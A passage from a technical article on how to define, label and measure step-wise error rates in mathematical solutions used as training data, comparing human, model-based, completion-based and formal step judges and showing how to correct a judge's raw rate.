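School examiners often apply the same principle. A candidate who miscalculates a length in one part of a question and uses it correctly in the next loses marks for the length, but can still earn "follow-through" marks for the later work. Examiners may give fewer of these marks if the mistake made the rest of the question much easier. A step-wise error rate has no such adjustment, so if a teacher accidentally turns a hard equation into an easy one, every valid step after the mistake still lowers the rate.

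Inherited errors may also be worth counting, because they are false statements that the student trains on too. Excusing them makes sense if the student mainly learns how one step follows from another. If it also learns the claims themselves, inherited errors could do harm that the native rate would leave out.

### One trigonometry problem, several error rates

The choice of rule matters even for a short solution. One multiple-choice problem in He and colleagues' appendix states that sin(α − π/6) = 1/3 and asks for the value of sin(2α − π/6) + cos 2α. Expanding the first term and collecting the parts turns the sum into a single cosine:

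$$\sin\left(2\alpha-\tfrac{\pi}{6}\right)+\cos 2\alpha=\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\sin 2\alpha+\tfrac12\cos 2\alpha=\cos\left(2\alpha-\tfrac{\pi}{3}\right)$$

The angle 2α − π/3 is twice α − π/6. Since cos 2x = 1 − 2 sin² x, the value is 1 − 2/9 = 7/9. Command-R's August version chose −2/3 instead, after 11 steps, which He and colleagues labelled as follows:

| Step | Claim | Their label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sin(α − π/6) = 1/3 | Correct |
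| 2 | sin(2α − π/6) = sin 2α cos(π/6) − cos 2α sin(π/6) | Correct |
| 3 | The product sin α cos α is 1/6, found by multiplying 1/3 by cos(π/6), taken as 1/2 | Wrong |
| 4 | cos² α = 1 − sin² α = 1 − 1/9 = 8/9 | Correct |
| 5 | sin² α = 1/9 | Correct |
| 6 | sin(2α − π/6) = 1/6 − 1/2 × 8/9 + 1/2 × 1/9 | Correct |
| 7 | = 1/6 − 4/9 + 1/18 | Correct |
| 8 | = 1/6 − 11/18 | Wrong |
| 9 | = (3 − 11)/18 | Correct |
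| 10 | = −8/18 | Correct |
| 11 | = −2/3 | Wrong |

They marked step 3 wrong because cos(π/6) is √3/2, not 1/2. In step 8, −4/9 + 1/18 should be −7/18, and in step 11, −8/18 should be −4/9. Three wrong steps out of 11 give an error rate of 27.3%. They explicitly excused steps 6 and 9 because each calculates correctly from numbers that were already wrong.

Steps 4 and 5 are harder to excuse because both take sin α to be 1/3, when the problem gives 1/3 as the sine of α − π/6. The true value of sin α is about 0.76 or −0.18, depending on which angle α is.

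The labels are hard to defend by arguing that steps 4 and 5 inherit this mistake from step 3. Step 3 seems to put 1/3 in place of sin α, but it doesn't state a value for sin α, and its claim that sin α cos α is 1/6 conflicts with step 4. If sin² α were 1/9 and cos² α were 8/9, sin α cos α would be about 0.31 or −0.31. In their note on step 3, He and colleagues also object only to the value of cos(π/6), so by their own account there is no earlier error about sin α for step 4 to inherit.

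They were stricter elsewhere. In the solutions by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, they marked a step wrong for taking sin α to be 1/3. Mukherjee and colleagues' instructions, which list unsupported assumptions among the logical inconsistencies, would also make step 4 a native error. Step 5 is less clear. It follows from step 4, because sin² α and cos² α add up to 1, so it could be inherited. But a judge could also read it as another bare assertion of the false value, which would make it native. The possible rates for the same 11 steps are:

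| Rule | Steps counted as wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues' labels | 3, 8, 11 | 27.3% |
| Native errors, with step 4 native and step 5 inherited | 3, 4, 8, 11 | 36.4% |
| Native errors, with steps 4 and 5 both native | 3, 4, 5, 8, 11 | 45.5% |
| He and colleagues' labels, plus steps 6, 7, 9 and 10 as inherited errors | 3, 6 to 11 | 63.6% |
| Everything from the first error onwards | 3 to 11 | 81.8% |

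Once steps 4 and 5 count as wrong, the total for native and inherited errors is also 81.8%, whichever kind those two steps are. Every step after step 2 is then wrong, so first-error labelling happens to be accurate for this solution.

Zhao and colleagues' rule is difficult to apply to steps 7, 9 and 10, which only tidy up an expression. If tidying counts as restating the argument, these steps are correct and the error rate is 54.5%. If it counts as advancing a wrong calculation, the error rate is 81.8%.

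None of these rates includes an error in the solution's closing line. Steps 6 to 11 calculate only sin(2α − π/6), but the closing line gives the result as the value of sin(2α − π/6) + cos 2α. He and colleagues didn't number this line as a step. If it counts as step 12, and step 4 is native and step 5 inherited, the solution has five native errors in 12 steps, or 41.7%.

The other four models also got the problem wrong, so answer matching treats all five solutions alike. By He and colleagues' labels, they range from 21.1% to 75.0%:

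| Writer | Steps | Marked wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R, March 2024 | 4 | 3 | 75.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16 | 8 | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 25 | 7 | 28.0% |
| Command-R, August 2024 | 11 | 3 | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 4 | 21.1% |

The March version of Command-R made no more marked errors than the August version, but it wrote only four steps. It got an angle wrong, assigned unjustified values to two unknowns, and answered 2/3. GPT-3.5-turbo answered 4/3, which wasn't among the options. Llama and GPT-4o-mini each calculated a value that matched none of the options, then chose an option anyway. The labels do distinguish mostly sound solutions from mostly invented ones.

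The centroid problem, like the trigonometry problem, has a doubtful label. He and colleagues counted six of the nine steps in the March version's solution as wrong and accepted another step that contains a false inference. The inference is that if three vectors add up to zero, rescaled versions of them can add up to zero only if each rescaled vector is itself zero. But doubling all three vectors also leaves their sum at zero. Marking this step wrong would raise the share of wrong steps from 66.7% to 77.8%.

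They were too strict in marking all 14 steps wrong in the same model's solution to the problem about signs. Step 3 reaches a false expression, |a + b + c + d| divided by |abcd|. Step 4 is the claim that this expression is positive if a + b + c + d is positive. That follows from step 3, so under their own rule step 4 should not count as an error. The error rate would then be 92.9% instead of 100%.

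In these three examples, a stricter reading of the definition changes a solution's rate by 7 to 18 percentage points. Some slips raise the rate and others lower it, so they may partly cancel when He and colleagues average over 60 solutions. But anyone who repeats the measurement by hand should have two people label the same solutions independently, since careful readers can miss an unsupported assumption when the algebra around it looks orderly.

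### Wrong plans and missing reasons

Some faults don't clearly belong to any single step. Suppose a solver of the rectangle problem finds that the width is 5 cm and the length is 13 cm, and then gives 13 as the answer. Only the last line is false, because the problem asks for the area. If the solver instead stops at "the length is 13", no line is false, but the solution still fails answer matching.

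Mukherjee and colleagues handle such cases with labels for the whole solution. A planning error is an approach that cannot work, such as solving for the wrong variable or using a theorem that doesn't apply. A solution has missing steps if it lacks its final calculation or conclusion. These labels are separate from the step labels, so they don't add to the number of wrong steps. They also instruct the labeller not to penalise a valid approach for being long or unusual.

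For the rate to count a misread question as an error, the labeller should treat the final answer as a step claiming that its value is what the problem asked for. This would also have caught the missing cosine in the trigonometry solution. Every solution with a wrong final answer then contains at least one native error, provided the answer key is right.

Counting a wrong plan as one native error may penalize it too lightly. A solver who assumes that the rectangle is a square makes one native error and can then calculate correctly from a side of 9 cm, with each correct step lowering the error rate. The solution can end up with the same rate as one that contains a small computational slip. Recording a planning label alongside the rate would distinguish the two.

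Another problem is that a step may be true even though nothing before it establishes it. In the trigonometry problem, Llama's solution needed the cosine of α − π/6, which could be positive or negative. It used the positive value, giving as the reason that the angle's quadrant was unknown. He and colleagues marked this step wrong. Either sign leads to 7/9 if the solver makes no other mistake, so the choice was harmless, but the solution didn't show that.

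Other researchers would disagree about whether a step that lacks justification is wrong. Sheng and colleagues' logical-gap judge penalised true claims without justification, while Yeadon and colleagues accepted plausible claims without proof. A partial test is whether a judge can check the step from what came before it. A solution that goes straight from 3w + 3 = 18 to w = 5 leaves out a line, but it isn't wrong, because a judge can check the result from the first equation. A claim that a complicated equation has only one solution may need a page of argument before anyone can check it.

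The boundary then depends on what counts as a basic mathematical principle, and hence as part of step 0. A standard theorem may be an acceptable premise in a university proof but not in a school exercise that asks the student to prove it. Labellers should settle this before they start. They can also give unjustified claims a separate label, so that others can calculate both a strict and a lenient rate.

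### Mistakes that the writer corrects

Models trained to reason at length often try an approach, notice that it fails and start again. Suppose the writer of solution A checks the answer of 44 and continues:

7. With these values, the perimeter would be 2(4 + 11) = 30, not 36, so w = 4 is wrong.
8. Going back to 3w + 3 = 18 and subtracting 3 gives 3w = 15, so w = 5.
9. The length is 2 × 5 + 3 = 13.
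10. The area is 5 × 13 = 65.

If every line from the first error onward counts as wrong, this ten-line solution has an error rate of 70%, even though its last four lines are sound and its answer is right. Yang and colleagues wrote two rules for such cases. Under Error Propagation, a step that builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it is wrong. Under Error Cessation, a step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new approach without errors, is correct. These rules make lines 4 to 6 wrong and lines 7 to 10 correct, for an error rate of 30%. Counting only line 4 as an error, because lines 5 and 6 inherit its mistake, gives a native error rate of 10%.

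Line 7 also exposes a weakness in mechanical tracing. It uses the width from line 4 and the length from line 5, both of which are wrong, so Mukherjee and colleagues' algorithm would label it an inherited error. But line 7 uses these values only to show that they can't be right, and its conclusion is true. The tracing stage needs an exception for steps that use a claim to reject it, and for proofs by contradiction. A proof that begins by supposing that √2 is a fraction doesn't assert that it is one, and the steps that follow from the supposition are not errors.

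A correction also changes which premises later steps can use. After line 8 replaces the width, a later line that went back to w = 4 would misuse an earlier result, which would be a new native error.

Yang and colleagues tested whether self-correction confuses process reward models, which are models trained to score the steps of a solution. They assembled two sets of solutions with right answers. One set had no wrong steps, while the solutions in the other contained mistakes that the writer later corrected. They then measured how often each process reward model judged the solutions to be correct:

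| Process reward model | No wrong steps | Corrected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

All three rejected more of the solutions with corrected mistakes. This shows that a score for a whole solution can mix up whether the writer ever made a mistake with whether the final argument is sound. It doesn't prove that they mislabelled the later steps, because a strict judge could reject each of those solutions for the wrong step it contained.

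Wu and colleagues separate those questions by shortening the solution before they judge it. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, summarises the text, keeping the steps that contribute to the final answer and dropping failed attempts, repeated calculations and assumptions that the writer later rejected. A faithful summary of the extended solution A would keep lines 1 to 3 and 8 to 10, and its error rate would be zero. Shorter solutions are also easier for people to label. However, the summariser might repair a mistake that the writer never noticed, and the original would then be judged too favourably.

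For a supervision set, the labeller should judge the text on which the student will train. If the developer trains on the summary, the correct error rate for this example is zero. If the student sees all ten lines, it also trains on the bad subtraction, the check that exposed it, and the return to line 3. Marking line 4 as a corrected native error records this, so later experiments can test whether corrected mistakes harm the student less than uncorrected ones.

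## Choosing and checking who judges the steps

Few teams can label a whole supervision set by hand. They can choose from five kinds of step judge, which differ in cost and in what their labels mean:

| Judge | Main cost | What a label records | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | Minutes of careful reading per solution | Whether a reader finds the step valid | Overlooks gaps, or rejects sound steps |
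| Prompted language model | One or more long replies per solution | Whether the model finds the step valid | Accepts errors, especially when the final answer is right |
| Process reward model | Expensive training, then one quick pass per solution | A score learned from earlier labels | Leans heavily towards accepting or rejecting |
| Repeated completions | Several new endings for every step | How often a model reaches the right answer from there | Accepts errors that the model repairs later |
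| Formal checker | A translation and a search for a proof for every step | Whether the translated step has a proof | Checks a different claim from the one in the text |

### Human annotators

People can apply the definition of a native error directly, so researchers usually test the other judges against human labels. But human labels are expensive. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScalePRM* that Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K dataset needed 800,000 human step labels to cover just 12,000 problems.

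Human labels can also combine two judgments, whether a step is correct and whether it helps solve the problem. In PRM800K, each step is labeled 1, 0 or −1. Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, read 1 as a correct step that helps solve the problem, 0 as a correct step that doesn't help much, and −1 as an error. On that reading, an error rate should count only the steps labeled −1 as errors.

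Untrained readers are not very accurate, even on easy material. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) had 195 US adults grade solutions to grade-school problems. They accepted 83.1% of the flawless solutions and found fault with 80.3% of those with both bad reasoning and a wrong answer. They spent roughly three minutes on each item, and trained annotators would probably do better. But a reader who rejects one sound solution in six would make a good supervision set look much worse than it is, so a single set of human labels shouldn't count as ground truth.

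### Labels from repeated completions

The high cost of human labels led researchers to a method that needs only an answer key. Math-Shepherd (2023) applied it to mathematical solutions, and later projects copied it widely. To label step t of a solution, a program does the following:

1. It cuts the solution off after step t.
2. It gives the problem and the remaining steps to a language model, the completer, which writes K different endings.
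3. It compares each ending's final answer with the key, setting m_k to 1 if ending k matches and 0 if it doesn't.
4. It turns the K results into a label, in one of two ways:

$$\text{soft label} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k \qquad\qquad \text{hard label} = \max(m_1,\dots,m_K)$$

The soft label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from step t. The hard label is 1 if at least one ending reaches that answer. Neither label measures whether step t follows from its premises.

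In Solution A to the rectangle problem, line 4 contains the bad subtraction that makes the width 4 cm. Suppose a completer writes eight endings from there. In six, it continues to an area of 44. In the other two, it checks the perimeter, finds 30 instead of 36, goes back and reaches the correct area of 65. Line 4 then has a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1, so the hard label marks a native error as correct. The opposite mistake occurs if the completer gets the same subtraction wrong in all eight endings from line 3, because line 3 then gets a label of 0 although it is sound.

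Writing more endings doesn't solve this. Suppose the completer reaches the right answer one time in ten both from a sound step on a hard problem and from a wrong step on an easy problem, where it repairs the error. With eight endings, each step has a 57% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁸), and with 32 endings, each has a 97% chance. The extra endings raise both steps' chances of being marked correct by the same amount.

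Xie, Xu and colleagues found this weakness in practice in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026). They compared hard labels with human labels from PRM800K, using seven completers with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The labels agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, and the largest completer was no better than the smallest.

The labels also depend on which model writes the endings. Yang and colleagues labelled the steps of 1,000 solutions twice, with two completion models, and the labels matched on only 79% of steps. Agreement was lower for longer solutions. The method also takes a lot of computing time. Writing eight endings for each of about a million steps took them roughly 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors, or 83 seconds of processor time per step.

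Xie and colleagues try to repair the labels in two stages. In the first, a language model reads each successful ending and looks for a later step that explicitly corrects the step under test. If it finds one, the ending counts as a failure. For line 4 of solution A, this would turn both successes into failures and change the hard label to 0. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 67% and 71%, depending on the completer and on which model read the endings.

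The second stage deals mainly with sound steps that the completer failed to finish. They train a process reward model on the corrected labels and have it score the same steps again. If its score r differs from the current label y by more than a threshold δ, the score replaces the label:

$$y_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r - y| > \delta\\ y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model is then retrained on the new labels, and the process repeats. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, the average score was 30.4 with the original labels, 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after both stages.

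They justify the second stage by arguing that few wrong labels remain after the first, so a strong disagreement more likely points to a bad label than to a bad score. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the labels still differ from human judgments on about three steps in ten. The higher test score shows that the procedure helped anyway, but it could also reinforce any mistake the model makes consistently. Even after this repair, completion-based labels are a poor choice for measuring a supervision set. They are better suited to estimating how promising a partial solution is.

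### Process reward models

Developers mostly build process reward models to rank solutions or reward a student in training, but these models can also label a supervision set.

The main problem with process reward models as step judges is that they are often strongly biased toward either rejecting or accepting steps. Yang and colleagues tested several on 800 solutions whose step labels they had checked with OpenAI's o1 and by hand. The released MathShepherd-7B accepted only 37.6% of the correct steps, and Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 35.1%. With either model as the judge, a flawless set of solutions would appear to have a step error rate above 60%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 97.2% of the correct steps, but only 63.4% of the steps it accepted were correct.

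The training labels don't fully explain whether a model tends to accept or reject steps. Yang and colleagues also trained their own model on the Math-Shepherd data, and it accepted 99.4% of the correct steps, whereas the released model rejected most of them. A developer therefore can't predict how strict such a model will be just by knowing which dataset it was trained on.

Many process reward models also use one score to judge both whether a step is wrong and whether it brings the solution closer to the answer, so a true but useless remark can get a low score. Pala and colleagues separate the two judgements. Their model first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error and whether it conflicts with earlier steps or the problem, then uses those predictions to estimate the reward. This raised the score on PRMBench, a test with 83,456 step labels, from 64.9 to 67.7. But PRMBench also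 tests for redundant steps, which can be valid. The error predictions are more useful than the final reward for measuring an error rate.

### Prompted language models and PERL

A general language model can judge steps without special training if the prompt explains the labels. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with PERL, their collection of labelled solutions.

They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve problems from GSM8K, MATH (a set of competition problems) and two collections of training problems, then sampled 50 solutions with right final answers and 50 with wrong ones. GPT-4o then planted errors in sound solutions and adjusted the later steps to match. o1-preview supplied the reference labels for premises and errors.

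Two authors read 10% of the data to check those labels. Of the 71 samples they inspected, four had a problem in the premises and five (7%) in the error labels. With so few samples, the true share of samples with faulty error labels could plausibly be between 3% and 15%. PERL scores therefore measure agreement with o1-preview, which is probably close to, but not the same as, agreement with a careful person.

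The main experiment compares two ways of showing a step to the judge. With full context, the judge sees the problem and every earlier step, and picks a label in one go. With premises only, it checks each step against the premises that it has picked out itself, and a program then traces the inherited errors. These are the shares of steps that two judges labelled correctly in wrong-answer solutions to GSM8K problems:

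| Judge | Context | Correct steps | Native errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Full | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Full | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |

With full context, GPT-4o recognised fewer than half of the native errors in solutions to grade-school problems, so an uncorrected error rate from this judge could easily be half the true rate. Both judges did better when they were shown only the premises, especially at recognising inherited errors.

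The low figures for inherited errors don't necessarily affect the native error rate. The rate stays the same if the judge calls an inherited error correct, and rises only if the judge calls it a native error. When tracing errors, the program can't label a step as inherited if the judge missed the earlier mistake that caused it.

Showing judges only a step's premises can also make them reject more sound steps. On GSM8K solutions with correct answers, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 91.9% of steps correctly with full context but only 65.4% with premises only. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 98.3% to 99.8% on the same solutions but fell from 98.6% to 91.8% on MATH. Premises-only checking is probably a poor choice for weak judges when the supervision set is mostly sound.

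Planted errors turned out to be easier than natural ones. With full context, GPT-4o labelled 75.3% of steps correctly in the GSM8K solutions with planted errors and 53.8% in those with natural errors. With premises only, the figures were 86.7% and 65.2%. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that tests with planted errors can therefore give too optimistic a view of a judge. They don't test the cause, but the way they built PERL suggests three:

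- GPT-4o planted errors only in solutions that had been right, so the problems were ones that a small model could already solve. Natural errors come from problems that defeated it.
- A planted error usually sits in a sound plan, like the bad subtraction in solution A. A natural error may come from a misunderstanding that shapes the whole solution, as when solution B treats the rectangle as a square. The text around it then supports the mistake instead of exposing it.
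- The averages cover all steps, and judges do best on correct ones. If the solutions with planted errors contain more correct steps, their average rises even if the judge finds no more of the errors.

Asking the same judge several times can bring its labels closer to human ones. Rahman and colleagues had Qwen3-32B check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. They labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of these steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

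They also tried giving the judge the reference answer, which they argue biased it towards passing flawed steps when the final answer was right and rejecting sound ones when it was wrong. A process reward model trained on these labels scored 66.4 on ProcessBench, against 67.5 for one trained on labels from 16 votes. But a model trained on single checks without the reference answer scored only 63.9, so the reference answer seems to have helped more than it hurt. The experiment mainly shows that 16 votes can replace a reference answer.

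### ProcessBench and Hard2Verify

ProcessBench, from December 2024, became the usual test for step judges. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 models to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level, and human experts marked the first error in each faulty solution. A judge must name that step or declare the whole solution correct. Its accuracy on faulty solutions is the share in which it names the right step, and its accuracy on correct solutions is the share it accepts. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, so a judge that accepts every solution scores zero.

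GPT-4o scored 61.9 as a prompted judge. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports much better results from models trained to reason at length. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 75.5 when it read each solution once, 78.6 when it judged each step in a separate reply, and 82.8 with a majority vote over repeated judgements of each step. The best process reward model in the comparison scored 78.3 with 72 billion parameters, so a general reasoning model with enough computing time can beat a larger model specialised for judging steps.

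Hard2Verify (2025) is a more difficult successor, with problems from recent contests such as the IMO and the Putnam. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, ran several open models on both tests:

| Judge | ProcessBench F1 | Hard2Verify F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.7 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-14B (extended reasoning on Hard2Verify only) | 71.6 | 30.4 |

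On Hard2Verify, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 88.1% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 4.4% of the faulty ones. The highest score that Zhou and colleagues report on this test is 51.1, from a 20-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to judge and Zhou and colleagues then adjusted further. None of these judges is a 2026 frontier model, and those would probably do better. But a judge that copes with school problems can be almost useless on olympiad problems, so it needs testing on problems as hard as those in the supervision set.

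Neither test gives the figures needed to correct a step-wise error rate. Both stop at the first error, so a judge could get a high score and still confuse native and inherited errors in the rest of the solution.

### Judges that are too strict or too lenient

Zhou and colleagues use "strictness" to mean a judge's general tendency to reject steps. In one of their examples, a lenient judge accepted the claim that (x − 16 + 100) − 25 equals x + 44. The correct result is x + 59, but the judge's explanation repeated the writer's arithmetic without redoing it. In another example, an overly strict judge rejected a correct step about the sides of a rectangle because of how the solution described the diagram.

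Researchers changed a model's strictness without retraining it. A judge typically writes one paragraph per step, and they recorded the model's internal activations at the line break before each paragraph. To make the model stricter, they took the average activation before correct rejections, subtracted the average before mistaken acceptances, and added the difference to the model's activations while it judged new solutions. In Qwen3-8B, this removed up to a third of mistaken acceptances. The opposite adjustment removed up to 56.5% of mistaken rejections. When applied to every solution, each adjustment made the other kind of mistake more common.

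Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. On Hard2Verify, telling Qwen3-8B to be more critical raised the share of errors it located from 12.8% to 18.0%, but lowered the share of sound solutions it accepted from 94.0% to 78.6%. A judge's error figures therefore apply only to the prompt used to measure them.

Voting didn't fix leniency in this experiment. With eight votes, Qwen3-8B accepted more of the sound solutions but still located only 18.8% of the errors. Rahman and colleagues saw a much larger benefit from voting, perhaps because their judge's mistakes varied more from one attempt to the next. A majority vote cancels random mistakes, but it won't catch an error that the judge misses nearly every time.

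### Flawed reasoning with a right answer

Sun and colleagues tested whether a right answer makes judges lenient. Their dataset, VAIR, contains solutions with right answers and deliberately damaged reasoning. In some, the problem no longer states a fact that the solution uses. In others, the steps are out of order, a necessary step is missing, or the argument is circular.

Nine reasoning models each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems and flagged at least 97.4% of the solutions that had both bad reasoning and a wrong answer. They did much worse on VAIR, where the best model, Claude Fable 5, recognised 83.4% of the flawed solutions, GPT-5 recognised 51.6%, and the older o1 recognised 25.2%. The human graders recognised 74.5%, but they graded only grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder ones, so the comparison somewhat favours the humans.

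To test whether the correct final answer caused the leniency, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open models had passed, raised each final answer by one, and recorded the model's activations at the changed answer. They then inserted those activations into a run on the original text. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts flipped even though the written solution was unchanged, about as many as when they changed the written answer. The correct answer was therefore a cause of the leniency, at least in those models.

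This doesn't mean that frontier judges miss up to half of all native errors, because removing a step or changing the order can leave every remaining statement true. In one VAIR solution, a collector has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution contains several invented "principles", but its statement that 20 is the number that, added to its double, makes 60 is correct. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. Sun and colleagues count that as a failure, although a judge looking only for false steps could reasonably give the same score.

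VAIR also shows that planted flaws can be hard to find. PERL's planted errors were mistakes in calculation or logic, and GPT-4o carried their consequences through the later steps. VAIR's flaws leave the answer intact, and judges overlook them more often. A sensible precaution is to show the judge only the steps up to the one it is judging, so that it doesn't see the writer's final answer in advance. This may reduce the bias but not remove it, because the judge could still solve the problem itself and compare.

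### What formal checking can reach

A right final answer or a confident tone doesn't affect a formal checker's verdict. If Lean accepts a proof of a statement, the statement follows from the stated assumptions. But someone has to translate the informal step into Lean first, and most of the difficulty is in that translation.

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for students in an undergraduate linear algebra course. A language model splits a student's proof into small claims and translates each one into a Lean statement. Another part of the system then searches for a proof, using a library of small results prepared for each problem. If Lean rejects an attempt, the system uses the error message to try again, up to a limit.

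Experts reviewed 137 proofs from 23 study sessions. They judged 1,038 steps correct and 117 wrong, and found four too ambiguous to classify. The translation changed the meaning of 18 correct steps and 22 wrong ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, so the matrix dimensions no longer matched. The statement wouldn't compile in Lean with the slip in it, so the system fixed the error instead of reporting it.

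Among the 1,020 correct steps that it translated faithfully, the system rejected 40, or 4%. Some used an unusual method that the library didn't support, and others left out the type or dimensions of a variable. Among the 95 wrong steps that it translated faithfully, it passed one without checking it, because it had misclassified the step as a restatement of a known fact. If the 22 wrong steps that it altered in translation also count as missed, it caught 94 of 117, or 80%. That is a good rate, but the experts followed the course's marking scheme, which could count a valid step as wrong for its level of detail.

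If the translation is faithful, a step that passes is almost certainly valid, but a failure may only mean that the search ran out of attempts. The library is another limit, because LeanSide covered 14 questions and a supervision set may contain tens of thousands.

LeanSide checks each claim against the facts of the problem and the student's declarations, such as new variables. A step that follows validly from an earlier mistake would therefore normally fail, even though its error is inherited. To find only native errors, the checker should assume the step's own premises, but not every earlier line, because earlier lines may contradict each other. In solution A, line 3 states that 3w + 3 = 18 and line 4 states that w = 4. Together they imply that 15 = 18. Any statement follows from a contradiction in formal logic, so the checker could then pass every later line, including an area of 1,000.

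### Measuring the judge and correcting its rate

For most supervision sets, a practical choice is to have a strong reasoning model judge one step at a time, without the answer key, and to take a vote over several runs. Formal checking can cover the parts that translate easily into a formal language. The raw rate of step errors found by any judge needs correcting against a hand-labelled sample.

Two people should label the sample independently, without seeing each other's labels or the judge's. It should consist of natural solutions from the supervision set, since a judge may find planted errors too easily. The two should report how often they agree, but raw agreement can be misleading when most steps are sound. Suppose each person marks 20 of the same 200 steps wrong, and they have 14 of those in common. They agree on 188 steps, or 94%. Yet of the 26 steps that at least one of them marked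 wrong, they agree on only 14. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.94, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If two people each mark a random 10% of steps wrong, p_e is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is then 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The two people then discuss the steps they disagree on, and a third reader can settle any that remain.

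Next, the judge labels the same steps. Its hit rate h is the share of native errors that it flags. Its false-alarm rate f is the share of all other steps that it flags as native errors. If p is the true share of native errors in the supervision set, the judge will flag a share q of all steps:

$$q = hp + f(1-p) \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{h-f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a judge flags 16% of steps, and the hand-labelled sample shows that it catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound steps. Then

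$$p = \frac{0.16-0.05}{0.60-0.05} = 0.20$$

The corrected error rate is 20%. In a set of 1,000 steps, 200 would be native errors, and the judge would catch 120 of them. It would also flag 40 of the 800 sound steps, for a total of 160 flags. A quarter of those flags would be wrong, and the total would still be lower than the 200 native errors.

The corrected error rate is only as accurate as the estimates of h and f. A hand-labelled sample of 500 steps from this set would contain about 100 native errors, so a measured hit rate of 60% could easily be ten points too high or too low. That alone puts the corrected rate anywhere between 17% and 24%. Errors within one solution often resemble each other, which makes the real uncertainty larger. False alarms matter most in sets with very few wrong steps. If only 1% of steps were wrong, the same judge would flag about 5.6% of them all, and nearly nine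 in ten of those flags would be false.

The calculation of f should include inherited errors, because a judge may mistake them for native ones. Inherited errors can also make f differ between teachers, because a teacher who tends to make mistakes early in a solution leaves more of them for the judge to misread than one who makes mistakes near the end.

The hit rate can also vary between teachers. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that judges are too lenient with their own solutions and those of related models, and that weak judges overrate the work of stronger models. Suppose two teachers both make native errors in 10% of their steps, but the judge catches 70% of the first teacher's errors and only 40% of the second's, with 5% false alarms for both. It flags 11.5% of the first teacher's steps and 8.5% of the second's. Correcting both with the average hit rate of 55% gives 13% and 7%, which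 widens the false difference from 3 to 6 percentage points and makes one teacher appear almost twice as bad as the other. Anyone comparing teachers should therefore hand-label a separate sample for each, and measure h and f separately for solutions with right and wrong answers.

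## Turning step labels into an error rate and a severity score

Two people can agree on every step label and still report different error rates for the same solutions. The rate depends largely on whether they average over solutions or steps, how finely they divide the text, and whether they include solutions with correct answers. The step-wise error rate also measures severity only partially, because a dropped minus sign counts as much as an invented theorem.

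### Averaging solutions or pooling steps

Suppose one solution has a native error in one of its 4 steps, and another has one in 20. Their rates are 25% and 5%, and the average is 15%. Pooling the steps of both solutions gives 2 errors in 24 steps, or 8.3%. With n_i for the number of steps in solution i and w_i for its native errors, as before, the pooled rate is

$$\text{pooled rate} = \frac{\sum_i w_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

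The pooled rate weights each solution in proportion to its length, so it is lower when long solutions have lower error rates than short ones.

This also happens with real solutions. In the five solutions to the trigonometry problem that He and colleagues labelled, 25 of the 75 steps are wrong, a pooled rate of 33.3%, but the average of the five separate rates is 40.3%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the March version of Command-R, which got three of its four steps wrong. Its solution counts for a fifth of the average but contains only four of the 75 steps. Without it, the pooled rate would be 31.0% and the average would be 31.6%.

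The labels in Mukherjee and colleagues' PERL collection give a pooled rate of 21%, which isn't directly comparable with the per-solution averages that He and colleagues report.

The average per solution better describes a typical solution. The pooled rate is closer to the faulty share of the training text, because fine-tuning usually sums the loss over tokens and longer solutions contribute more of them. Some training programs first average the loss within each solution, which makes the average per solution the closer match. Steps also differ in length, so someone who wants the faulty share of the text could count the tokens in wrong steps instead of the steps themselves.

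### How step size changes the rate

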